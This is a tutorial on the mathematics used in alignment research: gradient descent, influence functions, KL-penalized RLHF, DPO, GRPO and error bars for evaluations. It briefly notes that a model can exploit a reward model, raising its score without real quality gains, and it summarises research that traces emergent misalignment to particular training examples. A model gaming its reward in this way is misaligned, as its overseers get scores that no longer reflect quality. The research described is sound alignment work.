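The gradient alone predicts too large an improvement. Each weight moves by 0.01 times its derivative, so the loss should fall by 0.01 × (12² + 2²) = 1.48, to 0.52. It falls only to 0.79 because the slope becomes less steep along the way. The Hessian at the starting point has rows (36, 2) and (2, 1), so the second-order term adds ½ × (36 × 0.12² + 2 × 2 × 0.12 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.02²), or about 0.26, which raises the predicted loss to 0.78.

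### Choosing the step

Curvature also limits the learning rate. The parabola 5x² has a second derivative of 10 and its minimum at 0. The gradient is 10x, so a step with learning rate r turns x into x − 10rx = (1 − 10r)x. With r = 0.19, every step multiplies x by −0.9. Starting from 1, x goes to −0.9, then 0.81, and is within 0.13 of the minimum after 20 steps. With r = 0.21, every step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 20 steps x is 6.7 and still growing in magnitude. The limit on the learning rate is 2 divided by the curvature, which is 0.2 here.

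The two-weight network has a curvature of 36 in the direction of w, so its learning rate limit is about 2/36, or 0.056. A learning rate of 0.1 would have raised the loss from 2 to about 17 in one step.

In real networks, the curvature differs enormously between directions, which slows gradient descent. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the steep direction still limits the learning rate to below 0.2. At 0.19, each step reduces the distance to the minimum along the shallow direction by only 1.9%, so halving that distance takes about 36 steps.

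Momentum helps by adding up past gradients. The optimizer keeps a vector m, replaces it at each step with 0.9m plus the new gradient, and subtracts the learning rate times m from the weights. If the gradient stays the same, as it nearly does along a shallow direction, m grows to ten times the gradient. If the gradient changes sign at every step, as it can across a steep valley, successive terms largely cancel and m settles at about half the gradient's size.

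Adam, a very common optimizer for language models, also adjusts the step separately for each weight. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, after a standard correction for the averages starting at zero, this ratio is 1 or −1 regardless of the gradient's size. In the two-weight network, Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 would therefore move both weights by 0.01, to 0.51 and 3.01, whereas gradient descent moved w six times as far as v. The loss would fall only to 1.86, so a learning rate that suits one optimizer may work poorly for another.

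Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, describe Adam as a diagonal preconditioner that needs little compute. "Diagonal" means that it rescales each weight's gradient but ignores how weights interact. They explain that estimating the curvature more exactly often isn't worth the extra compute in training, because the gradients are noisy anyway. The noise comes from estimating each gradient on a batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

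Most researchers encounter this material as a list of training settings. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained with Adam on batches of 16 examples for one pass over 5,900 examples, or about 369 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.0001 over the first ten steps and then fell steadily to zero. They set weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, to 0.01. To repeat this training, a person needs to know what each setting does and what a loss curve looks like when the learning rate is too high, but doesn't need to be able to derive Adam.

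### What happens if a training example is removed

Data attribution means finding which training examples are responsible for something a model does. You can test an example by removing it, retraining, and comparing the two models, but doing this for every example in a large dataset takes too much compute. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

The mean of 1, 2 and 6 can be treated as a tiny model with one parameter, θ. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², whose gradient is θ − x. At θ = 3, the gradients for the three numbers are 2, 1 and −3, which add up to zero, so the total loss is lowest there. Without the 6, the remaining gradients add up to 3, and θ has to fall until they add up to zero again. How far it has to fall depends on the curvature, which is how fast the sum changes as θ moves. Each number contributes a curvature of 1, so the influence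 function divides the gradient sum of 3 by the total curvature of all three numbers, which is also 3, and predicts that θ will fall by 1, to 2.

The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The prediction is wrong because removing the 6 also removes its share of the curvature. That leaves a curvature of 2, and 3/2 gives the correct fall of 1.5. The influence function uses the old curvature because it calculates the effect of slightly reducing the example's weight, then extrapolates linearly to removing it. For a mean of 1,000 numbers, the same mistake would make the predicted change only 0.1% too small.

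With many parameters, the curvature is a matrix, so dividing by it becomes multiplying by its inverse. If H is the Hessian of the average loss over N examples, removing an example changes the parameters by about H⁻¹g/N, where g is the gradient of that example's loss. The dot product of this change with the gradient of some behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer, estimates how much the behaviour changes.

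The inverse Hessian can change the result a lot. Suppose the Hessian is diagonal, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and an example has the gradient (1, 1). Removing the example changes the first parameter in proportion to 1/10 and the second in proportion to 10, whereas the raw gradient alone would give equal changes.

This derivation needs a loss that curves upwards in every direction at its minimum, which neural networks usually don't have. The two-weight network fits its single example perfectly whenever w is positive and wv = 2.5, so its minima form a curve. At w = 0.5 and v = 5, the Hessian has rows (100, 10) and (10, 1). Its determinant is 100 × 1 − 10 × 10 = 0, so it has no inverse. Larger networks have many such flat directions, which are the starting point of singular learning theory. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers rarely train networks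 all the way to a minimum.

A common remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number to every diagonal entry. Adding 1 in the example gives rows (101, 10) and (10, 2), with a determinant of 102, so the inverse exists. But the method then estimates a different quantity, the effect of removing an example with the parameters held near their current values. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inverse by using random samples of parameters from around the trained model.

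### Approximating the inverse

The Hessian's size is the other obstacle. For a model with 100 million parameters, it has 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store in practice, let alone invert. The usual approximation is K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) breaks into three steps.

First, researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the second derivatives of the network's output. At the starting point of the two-weight example, this changes the rows (36, 2) and (2, 1) to (36, 6) and (6, 1). The omitted term, −4, is the error (−2) times the mixed second derivative of the prediction (2), so it disappears as the errors approach zero. For the usual losses, the Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative curvature, so damping always makes it invertible.

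Second, they ignore interactions between layers. In the example, this leaves 36 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each layer then has its own block, which they can invert separately.

A single block is still too big. A layer with a 768-by-768 weight matrix has 589,824 weights, so its block has about 348 billion entries. The third step uses the fact that each weight's gradient is the product of an input to the layer and a gradient at the layer's output. K-FAC assumes that the two vary independently across examples, so it can store two 768-by-768 matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients, and invert them separately. Together they have about 1.2 million entries.

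The independence assumption can be badly wrong. A layer with a single weight might have two examples, one with input 1 and output gradient 3, the other with input 3 and output gradient 1. The weight's gradient is 3 both times, so its mean square is 9. K-FAC multiplies the mean squared input, 5, by the mean squared output gradient, also 5, and gets 25. EK-FAC, a refinement, measures the mean square directly along each of K-FAC's directions, so here it would give 9. In larger layers EK-FAC can still be wrong, because it keeps K-FAC's directions.

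Hong and colleagues measured the effect of these approximations by training small networks on images of handwritten digits. They retrained about 5,000 times per setting, on random halves of the data, to see how well each method predicted the results. More accurate approximations generally gave better predictions. The third step accounted for at least 70% of the added error in every setting, but larger errors didn't always hurt the predictions more. After ten passes over the data, the Gauss-Newton step contributed only about 4% of the error but 72% of the loss in predictive quality. The networks were tiny, so these shares may well differ in a language model.

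Wang and colleagues get closer to the true inverse by summing a series. Dividing by a number a between 0 and 1 is the same as multiplying by 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² and so on. For a = 0.5 the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which quickly approaches 2. For a = 0.01 it should reach 100, but after 100 terms it has reached only 63. The same series works for matrices and needs only products of the matrix with a vector, which software can compute without building the matrix. Like gradient descent, it converges slowly in directions of low curvature. They found that good influence estimates depend on those directions, as the example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 would suggest. Their method, ASTRA, first uses EK-FAC to even out the curvature, so it needs only a few hundred terms where the plain series may need thousands. In many of their tests, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results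 of retraining was around 0.5. For one image network, averaging over several trained copies gave a correlation of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC alone.

### Finding the examples that misalign a model

Paulo and colleagues applied influence functions to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on thousands of examples of bad career advice. Another language model then judged about 45% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions to be misaligned. The researchers wanted to know whether some of the bad advice did more harm than the rest.

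They needed the gradient of "misalignment", which isn't an ordinary loss. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers. They then weighted each answer's gradient by the resulting difference, so that whatever aligned and misaligned answers had in common tended to cancel, as it does in a steering vector.

They used EK-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian. They had trained only low-rank matrices added to the model's weights, so they needed gradients only for those matrices, and they made the problem smaller still by compressing these gradients with random projections. They scored each training example by the cosine similarity between gradients instead of the dot product, so that a few examples with huge gradients couldn't dominate.

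They tested the scores by retraining, with 12 runs for each filtered dataset. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered it from about 45% to 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. The scores are evidently informative, though most of the misalignment remained even after the most influential examples were removed. *Concept Influence* (2026) used the same kind of test on datasets that were half harmless, and also found that some bad examples do more damage than others.

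Paulo and colleagues got nearly the same results when they left out the Hessian and compared only gradients. Perhaps a rough ranking is enough for choosing a fifth of a dataset. It wasn't enough for Sindlinger and colleagues, who tested whether influence functions could find the training sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They trained small language models from scratch with and without those sentences. Plain gradient comparison was consistently the weakest of their three methods, and K-FAC was the most consistent overall, but success varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples had the right pattern. For "The boy hurt himself" it was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the pattern every time.

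### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Some optimization problems have a constraint. Suppose a linear probe scores an activation by its dot product with (3, 4), and a researcher wants the smallest change (a, b) to the activation that raises the score by 10. The researcher then has to minimize ½(a² + b²) subject to 3a + 4b = 10.

At the solution, moving along the line 3a + 4b = 10 can't reduce (a² + b²)/2 any further, so the gradient, (a, b), must be perpendicular to the line. The vector (3, 4) is also perpendicular to it, so a = 3λ and b = 4λ, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Substituting into the constraint gives 9λ + 16λ = 10, so λ = 0.4 and the change is (1.2, 1.6). The smallest change that raises a probe's score by a given amount is therefore along the probe's own direction.

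The multiplier also tells you how fast the minimum rises as the constraint tightens. The minimum here is ½(1.44 + 2.56) = 2, and λ = 0.4 means that requiring 11 instead of 10 should raise it by about 0.4. The exact increase is 0.42. Similarly, the weight on the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning can be read as the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as a limit on the model's drift is loosened.

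### Convexity and Boyd's course

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The parabola 5x² is an example. For functions with second derivatives, this is the same as having no negative curvature anywhere. Convex problems are much easier to solve because every local minimum is also a global one, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

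The training loss of a neural network is not convex, even with two weights. The network from the backpropagation example predicts exactly 5, with a loss of 0, both when w = 0.5 and v = 5 and when w = 5 and v = 0.5. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 2.75, the prediction is 15.1 and the loss is about 51. If the loss were convex, it could not be above 0 there. The loss is not convex because the weights multiply each other, as they do in any network with more than one layer.

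Stephen Boyd's course on convex optimization is one of the strongest recommendations in the *Study Guide* by John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency. He expects the subject to become as standard in technical degrees as linear algebra is now. The course also covers about half of what he would want from multivariable calculus. That half seems to be gradient descent, Newton's method (which uses the Hessian or the Jacobian) and constrained optimization, judging by what he says students must find elsewhere.

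Some problems in alignment work are convex, such as fitting a linear probe with cross-entropy loss. Two researchers who fit a probe with the same data and settings should therefore get essentially the same one. Finding the strengths of features in an activation is also convex, given a fixed dictionary and a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Learning the dictionary at the same time makes the problem non-convex, because the dictionary and the strengths multiply each other, as w and v do. A convex optimization course teaches people to notice such differences and to understand why an optimizer slows down when curvature varies widely between directions.

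The course won't explain why gradient descent finds good solutions in networks whose loss functions aren't convex. Wentworth writes for people who want to do fairly theoretical work and are willing to study a lot, and for them the course seems well worth the time. Someone who mainly wants to run experiments on language models would get less out of it and can learn Lagrange multipliers or Newton's method when a paper calls for them.

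### When software is enough

For most interpretability experiments, evaluations and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the using level is enough. The calculus on Nanda and Smith's list consists of gradients, the chain rule and the intuition that backpropagation is the chain rule for functions of many variables. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (2018) assumes a first calculus course and says readers can start training networks before learning the material in the paper. Much of an ordinary calculus course covers integration techniques, which hardly come up here.

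Even influence functions are now available in software, such as the open-source library Bergson, which both Paulo and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues used. Users still have to interpret the scores, though. In one of their tests on facts, Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attributed this to rescaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A user who didn't know about the rescaling might conclude that models learn geography from datelines.

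Papers also use different sign conventions. Some define influence as the effect of increasing an example's weight and others as the effect of removing the example, so the same formula appears with and without a minus sign. Anyone who confuses the two when ranking examples by influence will delete examples from the wrong end of the list.

People who design attribution methods, write new loss functions or build tools from Jacobians should be able to derive these results. For theoretical work, Wentworth recommends working through backpropagation by hand a few times, and the two-weight network is a good place to start. A harder exercise is to find the gradient of the squared error |Xw − y|², as *A note on the multivariable chain rule* does. Each row of the matrix X holds one example's inputs, and y lists the targets. The chain rule gives 2Xᵀ(Xw − y), where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.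 If X is a column of three ones and y is (1, 2, 6), setting this to zero gives 3w = 9, so w = 3, the mean from before. A learner who then finds the Hessian, 2XᵀX, and uses it to predict the effect of deleting a row has derived an influence function for linear regression.

Researchers need proofs when they want a guarantee, such as that an algorithm converges on every problem of a certain type. As with the parabola, the proof has to bound the factor that multiplies the distance to the minimum at each step. For a convex function whose curvature always lies between 0.1 and 10, a learning rate of 0.1 keeps that factor at or below 0.99, so gradient descent must converge. The two-weight network has no such bound because its curvature in the direction of w is 4v², which grows without limit as v does.

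## Probability and information theory for language models and reinforcement learning

Gradient descent lowers a number, and for a language model that number is calculated from probabilities. Developers first train a model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. Both stages use averages of log probabilities, and most of the mathematics below consists of rearranging them.

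### Predicting the next token

A random variable is something whose value depends on chance, such as the next word of a text. Suppose people continue "The cat sat on the" with "mat" half the time, and with "floor" and "sofa" a quarter of the time each. The number of letters in the next word is also a random variable. Its expectation is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities: 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.75.

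The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B). A language model outputs a conditional probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Rearranging the definition gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B), so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has probability 0.25, the product is about 10⁻⁶⁰², which ordinary number formats round to zero. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the token probabilities. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed data, here 1,000 × ln 0.25, or about −1,386.

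Bayes' rule reverses a conditional probability: P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Suppose 20% of the documents in a collection are recipes and the rest are novels, and that the next word is "simmer" with probability 0.01 in a recipe and 0.0005 in a novel. Seeing "simmer" raises the probability that the document is a recipe from 0.2 (the prior) to 0.01 × 0.2 / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.0005 × 0.8), or about 0.83 (the posterior).

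Suppose a model gives "mat" probability 0.25, "floor" 0.5 and "sofa" 0.25. When the next word is "mat", the model's loss is −ln 0.25 = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms; in base 2, the same loss is 2 bits. The loss is the negative log-likelihood per token, so minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable.

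The entropy of the true distribution p, −Σ p ln p, is the average loss of a model with exactly the right probabilities. This is the lowest average loss any model can achieve, and in the example it is 1.04 nats. The cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, is the average loss of a model with probabilities q, here 1.21 nats. The difference, 0.17 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(p‖q). It equals Σ p ln(p/q), the expectation of ln(p/q) under p. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so it can lower the average loss only by reducing the KL divergence.

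The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. It follows that −KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0.

The order of the two distributions matters. If a model q gives "mat" and "floor" probability 0.5 each and "sofa" zero, KL(p‖q) is infinite because "sofa" has a nonzero probability under p. KL(q‖p) is only 0.35 because it averages over words drawn from q, which never include "sofa".

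### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer y and then receives a score, the reward r(y). Researchers call the model a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The goal is to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y | x) r(y), summed over all possible answers.

There are far too many answers to add up, and software can't backpropagate through the random choice of a word. The solution is to rewrite the gradient as an expectation, which developers can then estimate from samples. By the chain rule, ∇ ln π = ∇π/π, so ∇π = π ∇ ln π. This is the log-derivative identity. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so

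∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) r(y) = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇ ln π(y | x).

The last expression is the expectation of r(y) ∇ ln π(y | x) over answers sampled from the model. The gradient ∇ ln π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely, and the reward scales it. A positive reward raises the probability of the sampled answer, and a negative one lowers it. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the update pushes the probability of every token in the same direction, including any tokens that were mistakes.

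Suppose a model can give only two answers, A with probability 0.2 and reward 1, and B with probability 0.8 and reward 0. Let s be A's score minus B's score before the softmax. The derivative of ln P(A) with respect to s is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and that of ln P(B) is −0.2. Multiplying each derivative by the answer's reward gives an estimate of 0.8 when A is sampled and 0 when B is sampled. The average estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is exactly the rate at which the expected reward rises with s.

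Adding 100 to both rewards shouldn't change what the model learns, but it makes the gradient estimates much noisier. Sampling A now gives 101 × 0.8 = 80.8, and sampling B gives 100 × (−0.2) = −20. The average is still 0.16, but most steps go the wrong way, because B is more common and has a positive reward. To reduce this noise, developers subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the expected reward of 100.2, and call the difference the advantage. The estimates become 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, which still average 0.16, and both now favour A. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average unchanged because Σ π ∇ ln π = Σ ∇π, which is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

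The same derivation works for agents that use tools. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows that the probability of a whole episode also includes the probabilities of the environment's responses. These don't depend on the model's parameters, so their gradients are zero. A developer can therefore train an agent on websites without a mathematical model of how the websites behave.

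### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose A over B with probability σ(r_A − r_B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards and σ is the sigmoid function. If A's reward is higher by 1, this probability is about 73%. Because the probability depends only on r_A − r_B, maximum likelihood training on such choices determines only differences between rewards for the same prompt.

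Maximizing the expected reward alone has an unwelcome solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the rewards were perfect. In practice they aren't perfect, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that a reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

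expected reward − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The reference model π_ref is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution. The KL term is also an expectation under π, so it can go inside the first one, and the objective becomes the expectation of r − β ln(π/π_ref). Because r = β ln e^(r/β), this equals −β times the expectation of ln(π/(π_ref e^(r/β))). The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and define

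π* = π_ref e^(r/β) / Z.

The objective is now −β KL(π‖π*) + β ln Z. The second term doesn't depend on π, and the first is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the optimum is π = π*. (A Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the same result.)

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards 1 and 0. At β = 1, the weights are 0.5 × e and 0.5 × 1, so the better answer gets probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. At β = 0.25, it gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 0.98. A learner can check the result for β = 1 by computing the objective. The expected reward is 0.73 and the KL divergence is 0.11, so the objective is 0.62. Staying at the reference model gives 0.5, and always choosing the better answer gives 1 − ln 2, or 0.31.

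The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence, so the optimum is a posterior. This makes it easier to see how much the starting point matters. If the reference model gives the better answer a probability of 0.001, that probability rises to only 0.0027 at β = 1. If the reference probability is zero, no reward can raise it.

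The direction of the penalty also matters. KL(π‖π_ref) is large when the trained model writes things the reference model almost never would, but it can stay small when the trained model drops many of the reference model's answers. Ordinary training on text minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the data to the model, which heavily penalizes leaving anything out. Generative distributional control also uses this direction, and Korbak and colleagues report that its results are comparable with those of the usual penalty.

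The formula describes the end point, which real training may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) relies on the Bayesian interpretation but adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a certain KL divergence. The penalty can raise the reward model's score at the same divergence without improving true quality. Korbak and colleagues concede that their interpretation doesn't yet explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one set of experiments.

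### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. If the reward determines the optimal model, then the optimal model also determines the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for r gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z.

Z is impractical to compute because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β ln Z is the same in both, so it cancels. In the example at β = 1, the difference is ln(0.73/0.5) − ln(0.27/0.5) ≈ 1, which matches the difference between the original rewards.

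The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is therefore the reward model's loss with these log-ratios in place of rewards:

−ln σ(β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))),

where y_w is the answer that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. Developers can minimize it by gradient descent on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model and without having the model write new answers during training.

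Each step pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one. The step is scaled by β times σ of the rejected answer's implied reward minus the preferred one's. σ is 0.5 at the start, when the model equals the reference. It falls to 0.27 when the preferred answer's implied reward is higher by 1, and rises to 0.73 when it is lower by 1. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one drops further, so monitoring only the loss would miss this.

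DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF in the original paper's tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. But the derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it starts from an optimum that training may not reach. Lambert, who has trained open models with both approaches, writes that reinforcement learning still prevails over DPO, even though DPO is much simpler.

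### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a program extracts the final number from the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check might be whether the program passes a set of tests. The policy gradient formula stays the same because it does not require the reward to come from a neural network.

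A popular algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead has the model write a group of answers to each question, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, a measure of how spread out they are:

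advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation.

If four of eight answers are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If only one is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the right answer gets 2.65 and the wrong ones −0.38. Without dividing by the standard deviation, a right answer's advantage would be 0.5 in the first group and 0.875 in the second, so dividing makes questions with lopsided results count for more. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. Lambert points out that omitting it has a drawback, because a hard question with a single correct answer may be just what the model should learn from.

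If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Many developers therefore remove questions that the model always or never solves, and some keep only those it solves 20 to 80% of the time.

Both PPO and GRPO can take several steps on the same batch of answers. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by its new probability divided by its old one. If an answer had probability 0.2 when the model wrote it and 0.3 now, each copy counts 1.5 times, and 0.2 × 1.5 gives the correct 0.3. PPO and GRPO apply this ratio to each token and clip it, usually to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a good token that had probability 0.01 stops contributing to the update once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches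 the upper limit, because even a probability of 1 gives a ratio of only 1.11. "Clip-higher", which several later recipes include, raises the upper limit and so mainly helps unlikely tokens. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the clipping should have had no effect.

The original GRPO also includes the KL penalty, with β = 0.04. For each sampled token, it estimates the KL divergence as x − ln x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. The expectation of x under the current model is 1, so x and −1 cancel on average, leaving the expectation of −ln x, which is the KL divergence. The estimate is never negative because ln x ≤ x − 1.

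Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs and to the use of correctness checks, which are harder to exploit than reward models. When β = 0, the formula for the optimum doesn't apply, and any model that always answers correctly is optimal, even if it writes the same solution every time. The objective no longer preserves variety, so developers have to rely on the starting point, small steps and early stopping to maintain it.

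### Following a current paper

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) gives its training objective as a three-line formula, which looks forbidding but contains little that is new:

| Part of the formula | Purpose | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Average over questions and groups of answers | estimates the objective from samples | expectation |
| Division by the total number of tokens in the group | gives every token the same weight | averaging |
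| New token probability divided by old | corrects for answers from an older version | importance sampling |
| Clipping with separate lower and upper limits | restricts how far one batch can move the model | slope of zero beyond the limit |
| Reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | makes better-than-average answers more likely | baseline |
| At least one right and one wrong answer | removes groups with no gradient | zero advantage |

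Dividing by the total number of tokens differs from the original GRPO, which averages over each answer separately. The original GRPO gives a token in a 100-token answer ten times as much weight as one in a 1,000-token answer, so it penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (June 2026) includes a proof that the optimum is the reference probability times e^(r/β). The proof applies to an agent's entire sequence of states rather than a single answer, and uses an integral where the derivation above uses a sum. A reader who has followed that derivation will recognize every step, but would still need some extra reading on variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence.

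Notation causes more trouble than the mathematics does. The letter r stands for the reward in *Agentic Monte Carlo* and for the probability ratio in *Reasoning Curriculum*. A prompt and its answer are x and y in Rafailov and colleagues' paper, q and o in *DeepSeekMath*, and usually s and a in Lambert's book. Formulas can also disagree with the text. *AgentMath* (2025) reports using clip-higher, but its formula has the same ε for the lower and upper clipping bounds.

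A reader of this section should be able to follow the objective in a current paper, but not necessarily reproduce its results. For instance, Lambert notes that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. The usual fix is another importance weight, capped at a value such as 2. Recognizing that a training run needs this fix takes engineering experience, even though the formula is easy to read.

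### What to learn and what to leave out

The probability topics on Nanda and Smith's list for interpretability are expected value, standard deviation, normal distributions, log-likelihood, random variables, the central limit theorem and "maximum value estimators", which presumably means maximum likelihood estimators. The central limit theorem is mainly useful for error bars. People who work on training should also learn conditional probability, Bayes' rule, entropy and KL divergence.

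Learners can skip measure theory, which makes probability rigorous for continuous and infinite sets. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so every expectation here is an ordinary sum. Learners also don't need the coding theorems that fill much of a first course in information theory, or the counting problems with cards and dice that open many probability courses.

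The using level is enough for someone who runs these methods with existing software. They have to choose β and the group size, read graphs of reward and KL divergence during training, and know that a rising reward with a rapidly rising KL divergence may mean the model is exploiting the reward model. This level probably doesn't take long to reach, since ARENA covers policy gradients, PPO, RLHF, RLVR and GRPO in its week on reinforcement learning.

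Someone who changes the methods should be able to derive the policy gradient, the effect of a baseline, the optimum of the penalized objective and the cancellation of Z in DPO. Many recent methods change one term of a formula, and it takes a derivation to see whether the new version still has the intended optimum or a correct average gradient. Being able to do these derivations also helps with catching mistakes. For example, Korbak and colleagues want a model that never curses, so they multiply the reference probability of each text by b, but they define b as 1 if the text contains a curse and 0 otherwise, which would produce a model that only writes texts containing curses.

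A good exercise is to repeat the two-answer example with reference probabilities of 0.1 for the better answer and 0.9 for the other. At β = 1, the better answer should get a probability of 0.23. Adding 10 to both rewards should leave the probabilities unchanged, and a learner who can use the formula to explain why will also understand why Z cancels in DPO.

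## Statistics for evaluating models

People who evaluate models mostly get tables of passes and failures. To decide whether a model with 75 correct answers out of 100 is better than one with 70, they need statistics rather than more linear algebra. With statistics, they can use expectations and variances to estimate how far a result might be off by chance.

Statistics is on Iliad's list of prerequisites but not on ARENA's. The topics ARENA announces for its week on evaluations include building benchmarks and testing agents but not error bars, although the exercises may cover them. Researchers often omit statistics too. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any.

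### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Much of the current discussion goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) by Evan Miller of Anthropic, which treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. The model's score estimates its true accuracy on that population. The standard error is how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator drew new questions each time, measured as a standard deviation.

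Suppose the model answers a random question correctly with probability p, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of the score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, so the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% correct on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. On 1,000 questions, it is about 1.3 points.

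A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 72 to 88% for the 100 questions and 77.5 to 82.5% for the 1,000.

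When two models are tested on separate questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. If one model gets 75 of its 100 questions right and the other gets 70 of its 100, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about −7 to 17 points, so either model could be better.

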